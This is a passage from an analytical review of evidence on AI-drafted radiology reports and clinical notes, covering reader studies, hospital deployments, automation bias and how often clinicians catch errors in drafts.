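The comparison with a normal template probably favored the AI drafts. A normal template is itself a kind of whole-report draft, and it is wrong about every abnormality the patient has. If the patient has a pleural effusion and the reader forgets to change "no pleural effusion", the signed report misses it. The AI drafts were much more accurate to begin with, because their findings came from a radiologist's report. The result might have been different if the readers had started from a blank page, or if a real model had written the drafts and misread the scans.

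Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues published a much larger experiment in March 2025, using a real model. The review does not cite it, although it seems to fit the criteria. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* gives the main results. Five radiologists wrote reports on 758 chest X-rays from the public PadChest collection, first without AI and then in a second session with drafts from AIRead, a model made by Soombit.ai. Average reading time fell 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds.

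Because the session with AI always came second, practice may explain part of that saving. A later study from the same group shows how large such an effect can be. Five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays, using drafts from another model, KARA-CXR, throughout. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, their reading time fell by a quarter, from 25.8 seconds at the start to 19.3 at the end. Some of this drop presumably came from learning to work with drafts, which practice in an unaided session would not provide, so it would be wrong to subtract the full quarter from the AIRead result.

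The KARA-CXR study also provides early evidence on whether accepting drafts becomes a habit. The share of drafts that radiologists approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2% over the experiment. They may have learned to ignore differences in wording, or they may have checked less. They were still selective to some extent, approving 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. Hong and colleagues write that the growing acceptance did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and call for studies of how it changes decisions.

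The AIRead drafts seem to have reduced omissions. The radiologists' sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities they reported) rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for abnormal outlines of the mediastinum, the central part of the chest, and from 77.7% to 87.4% for lesions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. If the radiologists had looked only for what a draft described and the drafts had missed a lot, sensitivity should have fallen.

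However, these were the radiologists' second readings of the same X-rays, and a second look can reveal a lesion with or without AI. The published summaries don't give the number of findings that the radiologists wrongly added, so AI's effect on these errors is unclear. Two thoracic radiologists also scored the finished reports. The median scores were the same with and without AI, at 5 for agreement and 4.5 for quality, but the researchers reported a statistically significant improvement in both. With thousands of reports, a shift too small to change the median can still be statistically significant.

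One of the five radiologists, whom Hong and colleagues describe as skeptical of the AI throughout, became slower with the drafts. In both Acosta's pilot and the Munich experiment, one of the three readers also took longer on average. Each method therefore seems to save time mainly for people who are willing to keep the AI's text, who are also the most exposed to its errors.

### Whether radiologists like a draft and whether it is right

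Some studies asked radiologists to judge unedited AI reports. Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, tested a model trained on 8.8 million chest X-rays and their reports. Four radiologists rated reports by this model, by the original radiologists and by GPT-4Vision, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They decided whether they would endorse each report as their own without changes.

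Radiologists accepted the specialized model's reports in 70.5% of ratings, other radiologists' reports in 73.3% and GPT-4Vision's in 29.6%. If radiologists want to change other radiologists' reports more than a quarter of the time, many of their changes to an AI draft may have nothing to do with errors.

Errors were slightly more common in the AI reports. According to Huang and colleagues' review, the raters found a missed abnormality in 18.5% of ratings for AI reports and 17.8% for radiologists' reports. They found a false one in 11.3% and 9.7%. The larger gap was therefore in commissions. (The review's text gives the number of AI false positives as 1,527 of 8,580, but that would be 17.8%. The 971 in its summary table matches the stated percentage.)

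Even so, the raters ranked the AI report first of the three in 60% of cases. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* gives an example of an AI report that was both useful and wrong. The report described a broken left collarbone, which two of three reference radiologists confirmed and the original radiologist's report did not mention. It also suggested a left pneumothorax that none of the three saw and referred to a CT scan that the model had never received. A clinician who starts from this draft gains a real finding but has to notice and delete a false one that could lead to unnecessary treatment.

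*Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens after a clinician revises such drafts. Its model, Flamingo-CXR, wrote reports on chest X-rays from inpatients in India and from intensive care in the United States. Sixteen radiologists in India corrected errors in both AI and human reports and compared pairs of reports without knowing which was which.

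Errors in AI reports most often concerned the finding itself or its location, while errors in human reports most often concerned the finding or its severity. This suggested that a clinician and the model could correct each other's errors, so Tanno and colleagues had clinicians revise the AI drafts. In 80% of the inpatient cases and 66% of the intensive care cases, at least one of two raters judged the revised draft equivalent to or better than a report that a human had written alone.

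Results of 80% and 66% are compatible with revised drafts that were no better than ordinary reports, and possibly a little worse in intensive care. If the two reports were equally good and each of the two raters picked one at random, at least one rater would pick the revised draft in 75% of cases (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). If the raters always agreed, the figure would be 50%. Counting "equivalent" in the draft's favor raises both numbers.

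The 2025 journal version of the study, *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, also has results for unrevised drafts. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, at least half the raters found the AI report equivalent or better in 77.7% of cases in one dataset and 56.1% in the other. These figures and those for revised drafts come from different versions of the study, so the difference between them may reflect a change in cases or raters as well as the effect of revision.

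Both the AI and the human reports contained clinically significant errors. The test of revised drafts measured only preference, so it does not show how many of the AI's location errors the clinicians corrected.

### Impressions drafted from written findings

Huang and colleagues cite one experiment as evidence that AI drafts can add editing work. *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* (Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which used a model trained to write the impression from the rest of the report. Five chest radiologists reviewed 60 CT reports, 40 with an AI impression and 20 with the impression a specialist had originally signed. The radiologists could edit the text but did not see the scans.

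They spent an average of 18.29 seconds editing the AI impressions and 12.20 seconds editing the signed ones. This is weak evidence against AI drafts because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13) and the signed impressions were already finished text. Nobody in the experiment wrote an impression from scratch, so it cannot show whether the drafts saved time. Dictating a 35-word impression at 150 words a minute takes 14 seconds, not counting time to think, so editing an AI draft could be faster or slower than dictating.

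The radiologists changed 12.32 words per AI impression and 5.74 per signed one (p = 0.003), and they gave the AI text a lower mean score for clinical accuracy, 3.56 out of 4 compared with 3.75 (p = 0.009). A specialist had already approved the signed impressions, so perhaps almost half of the changes to the AI impressions were the kind that radiologists make to anyone's writing.

The AI did best on urgent problems, where editing its impressions took 10.94 seconds, compared with 11.62 for the signed impressions. In a mixed group that included chronic lung disease and nodules, editing took 23.55 seconds, compared with 9.24. That group had only nine AI impressions and seven signed ones, and the two sets came from different patients. Still, a summary may be harder to draft when the radiologist has to weigh several findings than when one emergency dominates the report.

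Huang and colleagues contrast this with a brain MRI experiment in which AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds and helped junior radiologists most.

### Forms that the AI fills in

A whole-report draft can be a filled-in form instead of prose. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, used a form with eight entries, such as left pleural effusion and enlarged heart, each with a menu of grades. Two medical students and six residents reported 35 intensive care X-rays, first by typing free text, then by filling in the form, and finally by correcting a form that an AI model had filled in. Sessions were at least two weeks apart, and an eye tracker recorded where the readers looked.

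The readers changed the entries they disagreed with and left the rest alone. The prefilled form is therefore closer to a whole-report draft than to sentence-by-sentence suggestions, even though each entry makes a single claim.

| Average per X-ray | Free text | Empty form | AI-prefilled form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, four novices | 114.0 s | 51.0 s | 31.1 s |
| Time, four more experienced readers | 62.2 s | 23.6 s | 18.8 s |
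| Time, all readers | 88.1 s | 37.3 s | 25.0 s |
| Agreement with experts (kappa), all readers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Gaze fixed on the X-ray, novices | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Gaze fixed on the X-ray, more experienced readers | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |

Switching from free text to the empty form saved 51 seconds, and adding the AI's answers saved another 12. The extra saving was not significant for the more experienced readers. Accuracy improved only when the AI's answers were added. The journal version, published in 2026, has the same main results, according to the summary *Structured reporting improves radiography workflow*.

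The AI's own answers had a kappa of 0.81, higher than any of the readers' averages. On balance, the readers' changes made their reports agree less with the experts than the untouched forms would have. Khoobi and colleagues suggest that the readers distrusted correct answers, which is the opposite of automation bias. The instructions had described the AI as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it.

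The gap may be smaller in practice. The AI was trained on the same hospital's X-rays and reports, so it may have learned local conventions, such as when to call an effusion moderate rather than mild. A disagreement of one grade lowers kappa but often would not change a patient's care.

In these experiments, only the eye-tracking results directly show how much readers examined the image. Novices looked at the X-ray 69% less with the prefilled form than with free text. Khoobi and colleagues interpret the shorter times as efficiency. The novices' accuracy did improve, but it was measured only on the form's eight entries. With either form, readers paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the heart and lungs, which the form did not ask about.

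The study's form had no entry for pneumothorax, although the hospital's own version has one. For the invented patient with the central line, a reader could have left out the pneumothorax and still received a perfect score by filling in all eight entries correctly. None of the gaze measures differed significantly between the empty and prefilled forms, so the form itself, rather than the AI, probably caused most of the change in gaze.

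In a similar experiment, *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* found a different split between the time saved by the form and the time saved by AI. Chest X-ray reports took 85.8 seconds as free text, 85.6 with an empty form and 66.8 with a form that AI had filled in. The empty form saved almost no time, so nearly all of the 22% reduction came from the AI. Reports made with either form were more complete and correct than free text, with no significant difference between the two forms. The eight menus in Khoobi and colleagues' study may have been unusually quick to fill in because they had no way to record bone problems or other abnormalities.

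The order of sessions could also have affected the results. Khoobi and colleagues always had the readers use the AI last, as Hong's group did with AIRead. They argue that memory had little effect, because accuracy did not improve between the first two sessions. The argument is reasonable for accuracy but less convincing for speed, which improved in every session.

In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two neuroradiologists reported 30 brain scans with AI and then, three weeks later, without it, so any benefit from practice would favor the reports written without AI. The AI gave them the position and size of each suspected tumor but wrote no report. Total reporting time was 27.9 minutes with AI and 42.9 without it for one reader, and 80.5 and 101.0 minutes for the other. Only the first reader's saving was statistically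 significant.

The readers missed almost nothing in either session, but the published percentages imply that the number of false tumors fell from five to one in the first reader's reports and from nine to four in the second's. AI can therefore save time and may reduce false findings without drafting any text. Some of the benefit in the other experiments may have come from the AI's reading of the image rather than from its text.

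### What the clinicians received and when

| Experiment | What the clinicians received | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues | Full CT draft with abnormalities highlighted | Normal template | 24% less time; no significant difference in errors |
| Hong's AIRead experiment | Full chest X-ray draft | Reporting without AI | 42% less time; fewer omissions of some findings |
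| Tanno and colleagues | Full chest X-ray draft to revise | Report by a human alone | At least one of two raters found the revised draft as good or better in 80% and 66% of cases |
| Serapio and colleagues | Findings and a drafted impression, no images | A specialist's signed impression | More words changed; no significant difference in editing time |
| Khoobi and colleagues | Eight prefilled entries next to the X-ray | The same form, empty | 33% less time; better agreement with experts |

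In each of these experiments, clinicians had the AI text before they began writing, and none were asked to record their own reading of the image first. The results therefore include any anchoring on the AI's conclusions, and cannot show how much an independent first look would reduce errors or how much time it would add.

Savings of 24% and 42% are much larger than the 7.8% with live suggestions in Munich, but the comparison is not fair. Acosta and colleagues timed everything from opening the case to signing the report, while the Munich study timed only the writing. Acosta's readers also had a template when they worked without AI, and the Munich radiologists did not. The larger savings are consistent with the results from letters and emails, but they don't show how much of the difference would remain with the same readers, cases and model.

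All the AI models in the table are old by the standards of December 2026. Serapio and colleagues used T5, which Google released in 2019. Flamingo-CXR builds on a model from 2022. The radiologists in the AIRead experiment did their readings in late 2023, and Khoobi and colleagues' model is an image classifier that cannot write text. Researchers still use some of these systems for comparison. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AIRead and MAIRA-2 alongside three other models on emergency patients.

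Newer models should produce drafts that need fewer corrections, so these experiments may underestimate the time that current systems save. It is harder to predict how the error results would change, because readers may check a more accurate draft less carefully. Acosta and colleagues set the error rate of their drafts themselves, so their results depend least on the age of the model. A similar experiment could use the lower error rate of a current system.

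## Whole-report drafts in clinical use

Radiologists now start from AI drafts in everyday work, on far more reports than in any reader study. Hospitals and companies describe speed gains of about 15% to 31%, less than the 42% saving in the AIRead experiment. Errors are harder to study because working hospitals have no list of correct answers, so researchers have to count corrections made after signing or ask other radiologists to grade a sample. The studies of image reports compare whole-report drafts with reporting without AI text, and none includes sentence suggestions.

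### Drafts at Northwestern

The best-documented deployment took place at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital academic health system based in Chicago. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) covers its use from November 2023 to April 2024. (The systematic review is by a different Huang.) The group's model is tiny by current standards, with about 211 million parameters, but it drafts reports on X-rays of every part of the body. It receives the current images, one earlier study, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name, which presumably helps it match that person's style.

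The model usually finished a draft about three seconds after it received an X-ray. The radiologist could then insert the draft by selecting a template in the ordinary reporting software, and correct it much as a senior doctor corrects a resident's report. Northwestern introduced the tool gradually by location and department, so only some radiologists had access.

The main analysis covers 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with drafts, about four-fifths of them chest X-rays. The comparison group was an equal number of X-rays that the same radiologists had reported just before they first used the tool. Mean documentation time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds (p = 0.02). The margin of error is wide, at roughly 8 to 51 seconds saved per report. The paper also gives a total saving of just over 63 hours, which works out to only 19 seconds per X-ray, rather than 29. The figures may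 differ because the 29-second saving comes from a statistical model that does not give every X-ray equal weight.

Publicity for the study emphasized larger numbers. HealthDay's *AI can boost radiologists efficiency without sacrificing accuracy* led with a 40% gain, which applied only to some radiologists, and described the drafts as 95% complete. Measured by edits, the drafts were much less complete. The median chest draft needed 31 word changes per 100 words and the median draft for other body parts needed 63, though many of these changes may have been stylistic. The time saved did not differ significantly between chest and other X-rays, so the number of edits seems to be a poor guide to how long they take.

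In Huang and colleagues' study, a control group of radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no clear change in speed over the same period, so a general speedup at the hospital is unlikely to explain the result. Leaving out any one radiologist also made little difference to the result.

Case selection is a more serious concern. The analysis included only radiologists who had used drafts for at least ten X-rays, which leaves out anyone who gave up sooner. Radiologists had to select the draft as a template, so they may have used it more for straightforward X-rays or abandoned it when the AI text looked bad. The earlier X-rays were consecutive, so they weren't filtered in this way. The two sets had a similar mix of body parts but may still have differed in difficulty. However, radiologists saved time across a wide range of abnormalities, which makes it less likely that easy cases explain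 the whole gain.

The averages combine each radiologist's first attempts with later routine use, so they may understate the time saved once radiologists know the tool. They could also hide a growing habit of accepting drafts, like the rise in approvals during the KARA-CXR experiment.

### What addenda can show

Radiologists later added a correction to 16 of the 11,980 reports written without drafts (0.13%) and 17 of the 11,980 written with them (0.14%). Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of interpretation did not change. But the counts are so small that, by a rough calculation, the true correction rate with drafts could be anywhere from half to twice the rate without them.

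A more basic problem is that very few errors lead to an addendum. According to *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark built from senior doctors' revisions of trainees' CT reports, discrepancies occur in about 3–5% of routine interpretations. At that rate, 360 to 600 of the 11,980 reports would contain discrepancies. Even if all 16 addenda corrected such discrepancies, more than 95% of the discrepancies would not have led to one.

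If the true discrepancy rate were 4% without drafts and 5% with them, about 120 more patients would have a report with a discrepancy. If radiologists corrected the same small share as before, addenda would rise from 16 to 20, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

Radiologists could also correct a smaller share of the errors in drafts, because a radiologist who has accepted "There is no left pneumothorax" from a draft has little reason to reopen the image.

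### Peer review and missed pneumothoraxes

Peer review is a better test because the reviewers look for errors. Huang and colleagues had radiologists grade 800 of the reports, half of them written with drafts. The reviewers did not know which reports used drafts or who had signed them, and they never graded their own. The four-point scale separated critical findings, which would change the patient's immediate care if reported incorrectly, from noncritical ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between reports written with and without drafts (p = 0.41), and neither did the frequency of omissions or extraneous content.

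The blinding is fairly convincing, since the drafts were edited and probably already resembled the radiologist's own style, but the sample is weaker. At the omission rates that Sharma and colleagues found for MAIRA-X, 400 drafts signed unread would include about 51 with an omission, compared with 32 for human reports. A simple comparison of two groups of 400 would have slightly less than a 60% chance of finding that difference significant. The Northwestern reviewers also agreed unanimously on only 61% of reports, which makes a small effect even harder to detect. The study is good evidence against a collapse in accuracy, but it could easily have missed a moderate decline.

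In a separate part of the study, software scanned the drafts of 97,651 X-rays over almost three months for unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention, without alerting anyone. In 33 cases, the radiologist described such a pneumothorax in the final report and notified the treating team. The software had flagged 24 of them. In nearly all of the other nine, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft reported no significant pneumothorax. This is the same error as in the invented patient with the central line, and a radiologist starting from one of those drafts would have had to contradict it.

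The true number of missed pneumothoraxes could be higher than nine. The final reports were the reference standard, so the 33 would not include a pneumothorax that both the AI and the radiologist overlooked.

The AI also found some cases before the doctors did. One patient went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called them back six hours later. Another was being investigated for pneumonia, and the care team didn't notice the pneumothorax until 11 hours after the X-ray, when the patient's oxygen level had fallen. The AI had flagged both. An early draft could have prevented these delays if someone had read it in time. Sentence suggestions can't offer this benefit because they appear only after a radiologist opens the case.

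### Two reports on every patient

A prospective study of 296 patients at three hospitals in China avoided the problem of case selection by having two junior radiologists report every X-ray. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, one radiologist edited a draft from Janus-Pro-CXR, a one-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. The other, from a separate group, wrote a report without the draft. A senior radiologist then reviewed and revised the reports before the hospital issued a final version.

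The juniors with drafts scored higher for report quality (4.36 compared with 4.12) and took 120.6 seconds per report instead of 147.6. The saving of 27 seconds, or 18.3%, is close to the 29 seconds saved at Northwestern. For X-rays with three or more findings, the saving was 16.4%. Quality scores also varied less with drafts (a standard deviation of 0.50 compared with 0.80), so the drafts may have helped mainly by improving the weakest reports.

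Experts also rated their agreement with each report on a version of the RADPEER scale. Juniors' reports averaged 4.30 with drafts and 4.14 without. Higher scores are evidently better here, unlike on the usual RADPEER scale.

Editing seems to have improved the AI drafts. At least three experts preferred the AI-assisted report to the unassisted one for 54.3% of patients. In the same test with unedited drafts, at least three experts preferred the AI draft to the junior's own report for only 30.4%.

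The difference in quality is less certain than it appears from the published 95% confidence interval, which runs from 0.216 to 0.283 for the 0.25-point gain. With 296 patients and the published standard deviations, an interval that narrow would require the two juniors' scores to be almost perfectly correlated. More likely, the analysis treated repeated ratings of the same report as independent. The result also depends on the two groups of juniors being equally skilled, because different people wrote the two reports.

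The scores are for the juniors' reports before the senior radiologist revised them. The drafts made the final reports safer only if the senior overlooked the additional errors in the unassisted reports. If the senior corrected those errors, the drafts mainly saved the senior some work. Counting the senior's corrections to each version could have shown which happened, and whether the juniors let through the model's characteristic mistakes. The model was weaker on subtle findings such as fractures, which are easy to overlook when a draft leaves them out.

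### First Read and the choice of cases

The most favorable error results come from Aidoc, whose First Read tool is still investigational but has the breakthrough designation that Reuter reported. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) carries the company's November 30 announcement. Aidoc called the study preliminary, and no full paper appears to be public. Subspecialist radiologists graded more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which reports had involved First Read.

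| Share of reports | CT without First Read | CT with First Read | Chest X-ray without First Read | Chest X-ray with First Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Discrepancy likely to be clinically significant | 4.4% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Other discrepancy (by subtraction) | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Aidoc presents these results as 45% fewer clinically significant discrepancies on CT and 31% fewer on chest X-ray. In absolute terms, that is 2 fewer per 100 CT reports and 1.5 fewer per 100 X-ray reports. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance with a sample this large. For example, if each column represented 5,000 reports, CT reports would have 220 significant discrepancies without the tool and 120 with it.

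The First Read reviewers considered about 80% of the discrepancies clinically significant, compared with 29% of the errors in the RadMatch experiment. They probably ignored most minor differences, as hospital peer reviewers tend to do.

The interpretation of the difference in error rates depends on how cases came to be read with or without First Read, which is unclear. Suppose that First Read has no effect, and that radiologists make a significant error in 10% of difficult CT reports and 2% of easy ones. If 30% of the cases read without the tool and 5% of those read with it were difficult, the error rates would be 4.4% and 2.4%, the same as the published rates. An imbalance that extreme would be surprising, but a smaller one could account for part of the difference, as could better radiologists adopting the tool first. Blinding the reviewers prevents them from favoring one group but doesn't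 correct for differences that existed before the radiologists wrote their reports.

Peer reviewers can also miss errors. If they miss the same share in both groups, the true error rates are higher than the published ones, but the 45% reduction still holds. However, drafts might prevent the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones. Reviewers would then miss a larger share of the remaining errors, and First Read would appear safer than it is. Later scans, operations and biopsies could reveal some of the missed errors, but only in patients who have those procedures.

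Despite these doubts, the First Read results are evidence against the fear that drafts generally make radiologists miss more. Drafts could have increased errors only if the bias in the choice of cases were larger than the published difference. The results are weaker evidence of how large the benefit is, and they come from the company that makes the tool.

### Radiology Partners and eight million reports

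The largest deployment is also the one described in the least detail. Mosaic Clinical Technologies belongs to Radiology Partners, a US company with many affiliated practices. Thousands of radiologists in those practices were already using Mosaic's new reporting software when it launched in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Introduces AI-Native Reporting Platform Built for Radiology Workflows* (2026). In an interview for Hall's *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (2026), Mosaic's chief medical AI officer, Nina Kottler, said that across eight million CT and X-ray reports, efficiency improved by 20% for CT and about 31% for X-ray when radiologists started from drafts.

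No primary paper with these results appears to be available, and "efficiency" can mean different things. If it means reports per hour, a 31% increase is a 24% cut in the time per report, and a 20% increase is a 17% cut. Those savings would be fairly close to the ones at Northwestern and in the Chinese study.

Kottler also mentioned an average improvement of 40% in "enhanced detection". The term suggests findings that radiologists reported only because the AI drew attention to them. Without a starting rate, the percentage doesn't show how many more findings radiologists caught per 100 reports, and it doesn't include errors that the AI introduced. If 3–5% of the eight million reports had discrepancies, a relative change of 10% in that rate, in either direction, would affect 24,000 to 40,000 reports.

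Kottler described a way to monitor drafts at this scale. A language model extracts the findings from each signed report and compares them with the AI's output. As she acknowledged, this measures only agreement, because no clinician has checked which is correct. When the signed report began as the AI's draft, the two may agree because both are correct or because the radiologist left an error uncorrected.

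She proposes that a radiologist review a sample of the cases where the AI and the signed report agree, as well as a sample where they disagree. Suppose, as an invented example, that the two agree in 950,000 of a million cases and that 1% of those share an error. An audit of disagreements alone would miss all 9,500 of these errors. A sample of 500 agreeing cases would contain about five of them, but an estimate of the total based on those five could only place it between roughly 3,000 and 22,000, so a useful audit would need thousands of cases.

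### Drafted impressions

AI tools that write only the impression are also in wide commercial use, but the evidence on their errors still comes mostly from tests outside clinical practice. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Rad AI, tested the company's commercial tool on 200 CT reports from a cancer center. Ten clinicians compared the tool's impressions with the radiologists' originals and with impressions from a general-purpose language model, without being told which was which.

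Independent radiologists showed no preference between the original impressions and the Rad AI tool's. The radiologists who had written the originals rated their own slightly higher for completeness (2.87 compared with 2.74). They may have recognized and favored their own wording, but they may also have noticed missing information that the independent radiologists did not, because they had read the scans. Such omissions would be easier to catch in daily use, when the radiologist who has just described the findings checks the impression.

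The general-purpose model's impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the originals and 34 for the Rad AI tool. Radiologists rated the longer impressions slightly more complete but much less concise. The three oncologists, representing the doctors who use the reports, had no significant preference among the three types.

All groups considered the risk of harm low, but the ratings of correctness are hard to interpret because clinicians who graded the same impressions agreed on correctness and clinical usefulness only about as often as expected by chance. The study did not measure editing, acceptance or reporting time, so it doesn't show how many errors remain after a radiologist revises the draft.

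### Sentence suggestions in routine work

The tools in these deployments supply a complete report or impression. It is unclear whether any marketed image-reporting product offers sentence suggestions and has published error data. The nearest equivalent is the Freiburg eye clinic's tool for discharge letters, which had no clear effect on how often senior physicians sent letters back.

A hospital with a system like Northwestern's, which already logs the drafts, the signed reports and the reporting times, could run the missing randomized comparison with little extra infrastructure. Reviewers would need to grade about 1,300 reports written with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Aidoc found on CT, and about 2,700 for a difference like the one on chest X-ray. Northwestern's radiologists reported more than twice that many X-rays with drafts in just over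 five months, so the trial would mainly require reviewers' time.

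## How often clinicians catch errors in AI drafts

The hospital studies counted errors in signed reports but not in the original drafts, so they can't show what share of draft errors radiologists caught. The earlier worked example assumed this catch rate was 60% or 80%. Measured rates range from about 20% to almost 90%, depending on the task, the type of error and the reviewer's experience.

### Seeded errors in replies to patients

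Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how many errors doctors let through when AI drafts their replies to patients' online portal messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the simulation, in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each answered 18 messages, starting from AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

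On average, the physicians missed the error in 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed it in each of the four, so no single tricky draft explains the result. Only one physician fixed all four. A physician could reword a draft and still leave the error in, so the share of faulty drafts sent with no edits may be lower than 66.6%.

Omissions do not seem to have been much harder to catch than false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a catch rate of between a quarter and a third for both in this simulation. But four faulty drafts could reveal only a large difference.

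Of the 20 physicians, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, although nearly all the physicians had just sent at least one faulty reply.

The catch rate could be higher in practice, because no real patient was waiting for these replies and the physicians may have checked them less carefully than usual. It could be lower if errors are rarer in practice, because more than a fifth of these drafts were faulty, and a physician who sees errors that often has more reason to stay alert than one who sees them once a week. The rate may also differ for radiology reports, because checking a reply can mean searching the patient's record, whereas a radiologist already has the image on the screen.

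### Wrong AI opinions about images

Clinicians may still miss many errors when they have the image on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks, rather than report text. Of 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

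Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These differences overstate the harm done by wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that the figures of about 80% come from readings with correct advice, not from unaided readings. Correct advice presumably helped, so the same radiologists would probably have scored below 80% without it. The 19.8% and 45.5% are still usable as rough catch rates, because a radiologist who gave the correct category had to reject the wrong advice.

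In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) in brain scans from 20 cases, once with AI and once without. In some cases, the AI marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones.

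This experiment gives clearer evidence of automation bias because the same readers judged the same scans with and without the false finding. But with only 30 ratings per group in each condition, it could have missed a moderate effect on the very experienced readers.

Teaching clinicians about AI errors may not be enough to keep them from accepting those errors. In one trial in Sánchez's review, physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. Sánchez is cautious about all of this evidence, however, because it comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

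### What the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% counts

In research on dictated notes, human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but professional transcriptionists did most of the correcting. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI documentation tools, cites these figures in a passage about clinicians who edit and approve AI drafts. Because the percentages are shares of notes, they don't show what proportion of errors was caught.

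In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 notes that physicians at two US health systems had dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with their own careful transcription of the recording.

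| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | Errors of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors. Physicians then cut the remaining 41 to 21, a net reduction of 49%. They removed only 29% of all remaining errors, which suggests that they paid more attention to the clinically significant ones.

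The 49% may underestimate what physicians can do, since the transcriptionists had probably already fixed the easy errors. But a physician working from the raw text would have faced an average of 38 errors per note and might have run out of patience. Zhou and colleagues also counted an error as significant if it could affect billing or a lawsuit, so not all of these errors threatened the patient's care.

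The physicians missed some conspicuous errors. When transcriptionists could not understand a word, they left a row of question marks for the physician to replace. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. A less visible error involved oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The physician had dictated a dose every four hours "as needed", but the software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it.

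AI drafts usually go to the clinician without passing through a transcriptionist, so the 7.8% is a poor guide to how many AI-drafted notes would still contain a significant error after signing.

### Errors in AI scribe drafts

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations, some acted or scripted, through three commercial AI scribes, which draft visit notes from recorded conversations. An AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each error that seemed important. At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes. The share falls to 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided.

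The panel confirmed 618 findings, but many were duplicates. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors, or roughly one for every two notes. In one case, a clinician had told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. Notes from two of the products also described physical examinations, even though the consultations were by telephone.

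Additions and incorrect statements made up 62.8% of the findings in these notes, and omissions made up 23.1%. In four earlier audits with human reviewers, by contrast, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

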